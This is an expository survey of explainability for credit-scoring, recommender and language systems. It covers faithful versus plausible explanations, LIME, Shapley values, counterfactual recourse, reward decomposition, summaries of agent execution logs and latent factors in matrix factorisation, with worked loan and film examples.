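# Explainability in recommendation systems and natural language processing: what makes their decisions hard for users to understand

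## What does it mean to explain a system's decision to a user?

Explainability is the field that aims to make the behaviour of automated systems understandable to people. The ISO/IEC specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines it as a property that a system has when a given human audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Explainability therefore depends on the audience, since the same credit model can be clear to the engineers who built it but opaque to an applicant who was turned down.

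Ordinary people encounter this problem in three kinds of system. A credit-scoring system takes a few named facts about a person, such as income, debts and repayment record, and produces a score or a decision to approve or refuse credit. A recommender ranks items for a person. According to the plain-language account on Netflix's help pages, its recommender uses a member's viewing history and ratings, the behaviour of members with similar tastes, facts about each title such as genre and actors, the time of day, the device and the member's preferred languages. It selects the rows on the member's home page and the titles in each row, and places the strongest recommendations at the top and on the left. A language system takes in text and produces a label, such as spam or not spam, or more text. A chatbot is a language system that receives a person's message as a string of tokens, which are words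 or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time.

The loan applicant could, in principle, list everything about herself that went into the decision. Much of what goes into a film recommendation is other people's behaviour, so the viewer could not make such a list. The chatbot user sees her own message but not the large body of text the model learned from.

### An explanation answers a question

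Definitions of "explanation" differ in how much they require. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, counts any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or the process behind it. This definition is deliberately broad and includes even wrong or unintelligible explanations; separate principles cover correctness and intelligibility. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which someone must extract an insight into how the system works and communicate it to the people concerned in terms they understand. On that view, a list of importance scores, one for each input, becomes an explanation only when somebody picks out the scores that matter, displays them and gives guidance on reading them.

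Whether an explanation is good also depends on what the person asked. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats an explanation as an answer to a question and matches each family of technical methods to the questions it can answer. Four of these questions matter most here.

| Question | Loan | Film service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Why did the bank refuse me? | Why is this film at the top of my page? | Why did it give me this answer? |
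| Why not another? | Why a refusal and not a smaller loan? | Why this thriller and not the new one everyone is watching? | Why this translation and not the usual one? |
| How does the system work in general? | What does the bank look at? | How does the service choose films for anybody? | How does it produce answers at all? |
| What would change the result? | How much debt must I pay off? | What should I rate differently to see less horror? | Would the answer change if I left out my age? |

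The second row covers more cases than it seems to. According to Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, people who ask why something happened are always asking why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't state the alternative. In his example, a woman opens a door, and we can ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, or why she opened the door rather than the window. Similarly, "Why was I refused rather than approved?" and "Why was I refused rather than offered less?" may have different answers, and a bank that sends every applicant the three inputs that most affected its decision may have answered neither. An answer to the question in the last row is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome.

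Liao and her colleagues tested their questions in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM and ended up with a bank of more than 50. Several are about things other than a model's inner workings, such as how often the system is right and what data it learned from. But the designers were reporting on users secondhand. They also worked mainly on analytics and decision-support tools, so the list is better evidence of what a loan officer would ask than of what someone choosing a film would ask.

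### One output or the whole system

Netflix's help page explains how a whole system works, which researchers call a global explanation. It applies to every member but doesn't tell any of them why tonight's top film is there. An explanation of a single output like this is called a local explanation. People can need both at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) gives the example of a doctor using a tool that predicts patients' risks. She wants an overview when she first learns to use the tool, and the reasoning about a particular patient when she treats that patient.

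If a model is designed to be small enough to read, one drawing can explain both the whole model and a single decision. Suppose a bank decides by asking whether an applicant's income is above a threshold, whether her debts are below a third of her income, and whether she has missed a payment in the past year. The bank can print the whole tree of questions on a page as the global explanation. The branch a refused applicant followed explains her refusal, and the nearest branch that ends in approval shows what would have to change.

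Many systems are too complex to draw on a page. Developers often choose large neural networks or big collections of decision trees because these perform better on the data at hand, need less manual preparation or come ready-made. Users then get a post hoc explanation, which is made after the fact for a system that was not built to be readable. Developers commonly produce one by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one and explaining the imitation. *Explainable Recommendation* (Zhang and Chen, 2020) similarly divides explanations of recommendations into post hoc ones and ones that come directly from a readable model. Liao and Varshney warn that an imitation will miss some corner cases and may even misreport what the original model computed.

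In the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that even the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that governs how much each token counts while the model processes a text. Researchers had taken these weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

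### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's main point is that faithful explanations differ from plausible ones, a distinction that much of the earlier literature had blurred. A faithful explanation reports what produced the system's output, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Phillips and colleagues make a similar distinction between "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful", but by "meaningful" they mean that the intended recipient understands the explanation, which is not quite the same as believing it.

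An explanation can be plausible but false. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant chiefly because of her postcode. The bank writes its letters with a separate text generator, which learned from letters written by human loan officers. Loan officers often cite debt, so the applicant reads that her debts are too high for her income. This seems reasonable to her, so she spends a year paying them down, applies again and is refused again. The generator's training did not tie its sentences to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe explanation systems built this way and note that their explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. The worst case they consider is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's reasoning.

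A faithful explanation can also be useless. A developer could print every arithmetic operation behind a chatbot's reply, and the printout would be accurate, but a layperson could do nothing with it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model performs billions of these operations for every word it writes, and describes the strategies encoded in them as inscrutable even to the model's developers.

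No one can tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful or merely plausible. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Surveys that ask people whether an explanation seems right therefore measure plausibility. Testing whether the explanation helps people does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer, though the highlights are unrelated to how it reached that answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because silly-looking highlights go with wrong answers.

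*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore counts usefulness as a third quality beside faithfulness and plausibility. Researchers disagree somewhat about how far usefulness is enough on its own. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging language models' explanations of their own answers by whether people can act on them, but holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The invented highlighter is probably not a counterexample, because its highlights help users only to decide whether to accept or reject an answer. The refused applicant needs the real reason because she wants to change the outcome.

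Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness to the model. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs but not others. How to measure those degrees remains an open problem in their account.

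### Seven aims, and a film that sets two of them at odds

Even when an explanation is faithful, the company that shows it may have a different purpose for it than the user does. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff list seven possible aims for explaining recommendations. Later work on recommenders has largely adopted this list.

| Aim | What the explanation should achieve |
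|---|---|
| Transparency | The user sees how the system works |
| Scrutability | The user can tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | The user has more confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | The user makes good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | The user tries or buys the item |
| Efficiency | The user decides faster |
| Satisfaction | The user finds the system easier or more pleasant to use |

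In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) had crowd workers recommend films to strangers and write each explanation with a specific aim in mind. One worker, who aimed to build trust, recommended *Back to the Future*, conceding that the viewer might dislike science fiction but arguing that the story and acting make up for it. A worker who only wanted to persuade the viewer to watch the same film would probably omit the concession, but one who wanted to help the viewer choose well would have to include it, because the genre may determine whether the viewer enjoys the film.

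Tintarev and Masthoff use a measure of effectiveness that quantifies the conflict. The viewer rates the film based only on the explanation, then watches it and rates it again. The smaller the gap between the ratings, the more effective the explanation. Suppose she does dislike science fiction. After reading the persuasive explanation, she might expect to give the film five stars but give it two, a gap of three. After reading the candid one, she would expect to give it two or three, and may well choose another film.

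An explanation can be persuasive without being effective if it leads a viewer to a choice she later regrets. Balog and Radlinski's own ratings could not detect this conflict, because their 107 participants judged how helpful an explanation seemed as they read it. In those ratings, persuasiveness and effectiveness rose and fell together, along with trust, efficiency and satisfaction, while transparency and scrutability were somewhat separate.

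An explanation can also be effective without being transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff observe that "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film even when the system picked it by collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in the behaviour of many people. The sentence can be true of the film, but it doesn't show how the recommender works. Some researchers call such a sentence a justification and reserve the word "explanation" for an accurate account of the mechanism.

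### Developers, regulators and users

Developers want explanations that help them find and fix faults, so detail about individual parts of a model is useful to them, but few other people need it. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort about 2,000 research papers and found that work from outside natural language processing rarely explained a model's internal components. Those papers came mostly from scientists in other disciplines, so the result is only indirect evidence about the general public, but loan applicants are unlikely to be more interested in a model's components than these scientists are.

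A regulator has to judge a system across many cases. Calderon and Reichart note that it might only need to establish that a model performs about equally well for two groups of people, and it could do that without learning the reason for any single decision. An applicant who learned of this result would still not know why the bank refused her.

"User" can refer to people in two roles. Liao and Varshney separate the decision-maker who works with a system's output, such as a loan officer or a doctor, from the people whose lives the output affects. The loan officer needs to know when to rely on a score, while the applicant needs to know how to contest it or get a different one. ISO/IEC likewise lists the "AI user" and the "AI subject" separately. With a film service or a chatbot, the same person usually has both roles.

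The following sections judge explanations mainly by what people in either of these positions need. Helping an engineer debug a model or an auditor approve it counts only to the extent that it also benefits those people.

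## Why are automated decisions hard to explain, and which methods address them?

A loan decision based on a few named facts ought to be the easiest automated decision to explain. Suppose a bank scores its applicants with the following formula, in which income and debt are in units of €10,000:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − debt

The bank approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and owes €20,000. She scores 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns €50,000, has missed no payments and owes €10,000, for a score of 9.

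The bank can explain the refusal by comparing her with the average applicant or by listing single changes that would each have given her the two points she lacked.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Points lost against the average | Change that would have secured approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €50,000 | 2 | Earning €10,000 more |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 3 | Not having missed the payment |
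| Debt | €20,000 | €10,000 | 1 | Clearing the whole debt |

Everything in the table is true, but she could draw different advice from each of the last two columns. She lost the most points for the missed payment, which she can't undo. Her debt took off the fewest, so a letter listing her two main reasons would leave it out. But if she has €20,000 in savings, paying off the debt is the one change she could make this week.

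### Why a short formula can still be hard to explain

In real data, a model's inputs are correlated with each other and with facts that are not among its inputs. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. A model fitted to the scores can therefore reproduce them by using race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal record. A lender can create the opposite problem by leaving race out of its model but keeping a postcode that largely stands in for it. A letter that gave the postcode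 as the reason for a refusal would describe the formula accurately, but the applicant would not learn that the postcode was a proxy for race.

Some models are opaque only because their owners keep them secret. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if its owner released it. Lenders also have an interest in keeping their models secret, but explanations reveal parts of them. From the table above, the applicant can work out that the bank counts a euro of income twice as heavily as a euro of debt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a lender who offers enough varied explanations risks revealing the whole model.

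Lenders also fear gaming, in which applicants improve their inputs without becoming better borrowers. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since raising one's credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. That seems right for missed payments, but it is less convincing for inputs that only happen to predict repayment, such as social media activity, which applicants can change without changing their finances.

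Decisions are also hard to explain because there are often several equally good models, and they can base the same prediction on different inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the inputs' importance rankings differed greatly between the two models (a rank correlation below 0.5). The rankings were similar for pairs of tree-based models trained on the same data, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In the paper's example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

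Each of those explanations can be faithful to its own model, so the explanation method isn't necessarily at fault. But the person affected may reasonably ask why the institution chose the model it did. The question is more pressing when equally accurate models reach different decisions, such as when one approves a loan and another denies it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier description of this as a "crisis of justifiability".

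Finally, staff may combine the score with other information. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin notes that judges have to consider it separately, though many may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file. A defendant could not learn from an explanation of the score how the judge adjusted it or whether somebody had mistyped his age.

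### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Nobody needs a special method to find the weights in the bank's formula. If the bank replaced it with a thousand decision trees, however, staff could see what went in and what came out but could not follow the calculation. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deals with such a model by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for a loan could go as follows:

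1. Describe the case in terms a person can read, such as income, missed payments and debt.
2. Create a large number of variations on the case by changing these at random.
3. Run the original model on each variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, limit it to a few inputs, and show the user its coefficients.

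LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g approximates the original model f on the variations, π weights the variations by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. With 5,000 variations, explaining one output of a thousand-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop.

For the bank's formula, this procedure would return coefficients of 2, −3 and −1 for every applicant, because the formula is linear. The result could vary if the bank instead ignored debt up to €25,000 and subtracted five points for any higher debt. For an applicant who owes €20,000, varying her debt by up to €2,000 would give debt a coefficient of zero, while varying it by up to €20,000 would make debt look important. Both surrogates describe the model correctly over the range they cover, so the explanation depends on how wide a range the developer chose.

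Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear surrogate may exist if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variations and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the surrogate also introduces uncertainty. For instance, two runs on the same application can produce somewhat different coefficients because the variations are random.

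### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

LIME's coefficients show how the applicant's score would change if an input changed, but not how much each input contributed to the score. A person with exactly average income would still see a coefficient of 2 for income, even though her income did not move her score above or below the average.

Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, measure contributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them in a family of methods called SHAP. The calculation starts from the average prediction, as though the bank knew nothing about the applicant. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and notes how far each one moves the expected score. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the movements. The share of input i is

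φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i.

If the inputs are independent, their order doesn't affect their shares under the bank's formula. Each share is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. This gives −2 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −1 for debt, which match the points lost in the table. The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank took two more points from anyone who had missed a payment and also owed €20,000 or more. The applicant would then score 1. The extra penalty would be assigned to whichever of those two inputs came second, so averaging over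 the orders would split it evenly. The shares would be −2 for income, −4 for the missed payment and −2 for debt.

Some methods explain a prediction by giving each input a number, its share, and adding up the shares. Lundberg and Lee prove that among these explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The shares must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, an absent input must get a share of zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share must not fall.

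This proof leaves open which baseline to use. Guidance on US credit law, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, suggests comparing a refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed earn €40,000 on average, have missed no payments and owe €30,000. Compared with them, the applicant lost three points for the missed payment, lost none for income and gained one for her debt.

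The proof also doesn't settle what to assume about inputs not yet revealed. Suppose an income of €40,000 always went with a debt of €20,000, and vice versa. Whichever input was revealed first would be credited with all three of their points, so each would end up with a share of −1.5 instead of −2 and −1, even though the formula and the applicant had not changed. The split into −2 and −1 describes only the bank's formula, while the even split also reflects the link between income and debt. *GRANITE* (2026) reports the same effect, in which correlated inputs make attributions differ even for an input that enters the model linearly.

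Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of groups doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression can produce these estimates if it weights its variations in a particular way.

### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation gives no shares at all. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a lender tells an applicant that he was denied a loan because he earned £30,000 and would have been offered one had he earned £45,000. To find such a statement, they keep the model fixed and search for an altered application x′ that minimises

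λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the score to reach and d is the distance between the real application x and the altered one. The first part penalises missing the target score and the second penalises large changes. After each solution they increase λ, which makes missing the target more costly, and solve again until the score is close enough.

Their preferred distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by that input's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation):

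d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance favours changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short, but it also makes the advice depend on the lender's other customers. If incomes at a bank typically vary by €20,000 and debts by €10,000, then earning €10,000 more is a change of size 0.5 and clearing a €20,000 debt is a change of size 2. Leaving aside the missed payment, the bank would tell the applicant to raise her income. A second bank might use the same formula but have customers whose incomes vary by €5,000 and debts by €20,000. The changes would then have sizes 2 and 1, so it would tell her to clear the debt.

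Wachter and colleagues saw this sensitivity in their own tests. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With an unscaled distance, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the changes were mostly to earlier grades and included an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, earlier grades stayed the same, and only the exam score and, for black students, race changed.

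That last result is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But, as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach a different outcome. There are three such ways for the refused applicant, and there may be far more in a model with more inputs. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that counterfactuals giving sufficient reasons always exist, though there can be many of them, while those giving necessary reasons are concise but may not exist. Both kinds are generally hard to compute.

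### Can the applicant make the change?

A refused applicant may want to know how to improve her chances next time. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within her control. The paper's method searches for the easiest change that would get her approved, and it considers only changes she could actually make, which excludes lowering her age or removing her degree. If the search finds no such change, this proves that she has no recourse under the model.

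Recourse can disappear without anyone intending it. Ustun and colleagues trained credit models on data about 30,000 people, varying a setting that pushes a model to use fewer inputs. This hardly affected the error rate, but some models left part of the population with no way to get approved. One cause was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults. The same change would help the applicant in the worked example, because the missed payment would eventually stop counting.

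In another test, they left people under 35 out of the training data, as can happen when young adults have too little credit history. They measured the difficulty of recourse by how far a person must move relative to other people. Under this model, the median young adult had to shift at least one input by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. One list of changes for a 28-year-old included falling 60 to 89 days behind on a payment, which accurately described the model but was terrible advice.

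A person may be unable to make even a sensible change to one input without changing others. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that he needs a higher income and takes a better-paid job. The move resets his length of employment, which the model also uses, and the lender refuses him again. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how. They propose searching for actions and calculating each action's effect on all the inputs. This requires knowing how the inputs causally affect one another. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without a full causal model.

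The requirements for approval can also change while an applicant is working to meet them, because lenders retrain their models and the advice itself can change who applies. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and Fabris (2025) study settings where applicants compete for limited places, so the threshold for acceptance may rise if many people follow the same recommendation. They design recommendations to stay valid for a fixed period.

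How well an explanation fits a person's circumstances also matters. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises earlier user studies and reports that people generally see counterfactuals as more actionable than lists of important inputs, but that counterfactuals may be worse than such lists when they don't suit people's needs. "Clear your debt" is good advice for the applicant with savings, but it might be less useful to one without savings than knowing that the missed payment counted most.

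### When methods disagree

Practitioners regularly see explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution at work, and 21 had often seen such disagreements. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

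Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and other researchers and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, respondents either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know.

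Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities, with different baselines or different ways of removing an input. On this view, a disagreement indicates a fault only when everything else is the same, for example when one method gives different rankings on repeated runs. The worked example supports this, since all its answers were correct. But a letter to an applicant rarely mentions a baseline, so if the bank is free to choose among several correct answers, it can give the least embarrassing one without the applicant being able to tell.

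### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, not with complex models that are explained afterward. Her reasoning is that any explanation simpler than the original model will differ from it on some inputs, so a person who receives one can't tell whether it is wrong in her case. This argument is strongest against surrogate models. A single counterfactual can be exactly true, because a bank can check it by running the altered application through the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database.

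Her best-known example is a set of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found the rules by minimising the share of mistakes plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is computationally hard in general, but on the Florida data it finished in under a minute.

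The usual reply is that on some tasks no readable model is as accurate as a complex one. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues make a similar claim about deep neural networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but she has not come across such a task in her work on health, justice, energy and finance. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared inputs.

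For loans, Rudin's argument for readable models seems stronger than the opposing one. The opposing remarks are general and not about credit scoring, and a lender can build a readable model to see whether it performs worse. It is much less clear that her argument extends to systems whose inputs are free text or the behaviour of millions of people. A readable model also solves only part of the applicant's problem. The applicant could work out every change in the table from the bank's published formula, but Ustun and colleagues found people without recourse under linear models that are just as easy to read.

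### Decisions made in sequence

Every method so far explains a single decision from the inputs available at that moment. Some systems make a series of decisions, each based on what is predicted to happen later. Suppose a bank uses reinforcement learning to train software that decides each month whether to raise a customer's credit limit. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") tries actions, receives rewards and learns to estimate the total future reward each action will bring. A customer with healthy finances asks why the software didn't raise her limit in September. A feature attribution might point to her current balance, but it would leave out the losses the software predicts for January, after she has done her Christmas shopping on credit.

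Reward decomposition makes such a reason visible. For each action, the agent learns a separate estimate of each kind of future reward instead of a single overall estimate, and it picks the action with the highest total.

| Expected future reward | Keep the limit | Raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interest earned | 4 | 7 |
| Losses from default | −1 | −6 |
| Losses from closed accounts | −1 | 0 |
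| Total | 2 | 1 |

Keeping the limit gives up three points of interest and risks one point from customers leaving, but it avoids five points of default losses. This explanation is faithful to the choice because the agent does compare these totals. It doesn't explain why the agent predicts such heavy losses for this customer. Developers can use this method only if they split the reward into parts before training.

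A "why not" contrast answers the customer's question more directly. The developer forces the alternative action in a simulation, lets the agent continue, and compares the two futures. In this case, she pays her bill in January if the limit stays the same, but borrows more before Christmas and misses a payment if it is raised. The comparison shows her what the refusal was meant to prevent, though it is only as reliable as the simulation's prediction of her behaviour.

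Explanations of this kind can help people follow what agents do. In a user study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants read explanations of how a team of agents divided up tasks, in one case on a search-and-rescue mission. They answered significantly more questions correctly, on all three types of question, than people who read explanations from an existing method. The existing method described each agent separately and left out how their tasks depended on one another.

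Language models can turn such material into fluent answers, but these may be unfaithful, and people may not prefer them. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), which concerns robots that follow a tree of explicit rules, cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones built from fixed templates.

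### Why an agent's log is not an explanation

AI agents built on language models carry out errands such as shopping or sending email by using a series of tools, and the software can log every step. Suppose a user asks an agent for an exchangeable train ticket and it buys one that she can't exchange. The log lists 60 steps, including the search, the fares page and the payment. The agent paid even though none of the pages it opened gave the exchange terms. To discover this from the log, she would have to read all 60 steps and notice that the terms were missing.

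Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to turn logs into explanations for ordinary users. Their method breaks the user's goal into separate requirements, such as "the ticket is exchangeable". For each requirement at each step, it records whether the agent next acts as though the requirement is settled, and whether the log contains evidence for it, either in the agent's own notes or in a tool's output. If the agent acts this way without either kind of evidence, the method labels the requirement "ungrounded", as it would the exchange terms. A language model then writes a summary for the user from this structured report, without going back to the raw log.

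They tested the method on 548 logs of agents answering research questions with tools such as web search. People wrote reference reports for a sample of 32 logs. Under strict matching, the method's reports captured 82% of the content in the reference reports, compared with 6% for reports that the same language model filled in directly from the log. Human raters found 73% of the summaries written directly from the logs reasonably complete, but judged 46% unfaithful. They judged none of the summaries written from the structured reports unfaithful.

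The ratings also show that a summary of an agent's work can easily be plausible without being faithful. A second language model rated 83% of the summaries written straight from the logs as good overall, while people rated only 22% of them as good. All the summaries came from one small model, so a stronger model might do better without the structured report. The study measured the quality of the summaries but did not test whether users could then predict or correct what an agent would do.

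Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the log records. If the agent preferred one train company because of a pattern it learned in training, that reason would not appear in the log or in even a perfectly accurate summary of it.

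## What makes a recommendation hard to explain?

Recommenders often calculate with numbers that have no agreed meaning. A film service, for example, has a huge table with a row for each user, a column for each film and a rating wherever a user has rated a film. Most cells are empty. Collaborative filtering predicts the missing ratings from patterns in many people's ratings. Matrix factorisation, a classic way to do this, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers called latent factors. It predicts a rating by multiplying each of the user's factors by the item's corresponding factor and adding up the products, which gives the dot product of the two lists.

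Suppose a viewer has the factors (1.2, 0.5) and a film has the factors (2, 1). The service predicts that she would give the film 1.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.9 stars.

No engineer chooses the factors. The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them to minimise

Σ (r − p · q)² + λ × (Σ |p|² + Σ |q|²)

where r is a known rating, p and q are the factors of the user and the item, and |p| and |q| are the lengths of those lists if one draws them as arrows. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large factors, which keeps the model from fitting accidents in a few people's ratings. The developer sets its strength, λ.

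### Why latent factors have no fixed meaning

The first factor accounted for 2.4 of the 2.9 stars, so a developer might want to report it as the main reason. If the films that score high on this factor include many war films and documentaries, he might name it "seriousness" and tell the viewer that she likes serious films.

The factors are coordinates, so they depend on the choice of axes. If the developer rotates every user's and every film's pair of numbers by the same angle, all the predictions stay the same, but each factor's share of each prediction changes.

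| Turn | Viewer | Film | Stars from factor 1 | Stars from factor 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 45 degrees | (0.49, 1.20) | (0.71, 2.12) | 0.35 | 2.55 | 2.9 |
| 90 degrees | (−0.5, 1.2) | (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The turn of 45 degrees creates a new split, whereas the turn of 90 degrees only makes the factors trade places. Every version fits the ratings equally well, and the penalty is also the same because turning an arrow doesn't change its length, so there is no basis for choosing one version as the right one. Two training runs can therefore end with the factors at different angles, and the "seriousness" in one model may have no counterpart in the next.

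Developers can rule out most ways of rotating the factors by adding a condition, such as allowing no negative numbers, but the name of a factor would still be somebody's interpretation. Two films with similar factors stay close together under any rotation, so "this resembles a film you liked" can remain valid when "you like serious films" does not.

### Causes in other people's data

A film's factors come mostly from strangers' ratings. If their new ratings change its factors from (2, 1) to (2, −1), a viewer's predicted rating drops from 2.9 to 1.9, although neither she nor the film has changed.

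A full explanation of that drop might list thousands of ratings, each with a tiny effect. The service could not show her the list without revealing what other members watch. Even a summary such as "people near you watched this" can reveal what a neighbour watches if only a few people in her town have seen the film.

Social networks use other people's behaviour in similar ways. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023 and updated in 2025. One component groups about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, and X uses the resulting similarity scores to find and rank posts. The published code contains no explanation of what any community represents. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes comments in newer X code. According to these comments, reporting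 a post mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reported it. A user may therefore miss a post because strangers with similar habits reported it, and she has no way to find this out.

### Behaviour is a trace, not a reason

The user's behavior is also hard to interpret. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true. Watch time alone can't reliably separate these reasons. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The test results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness.

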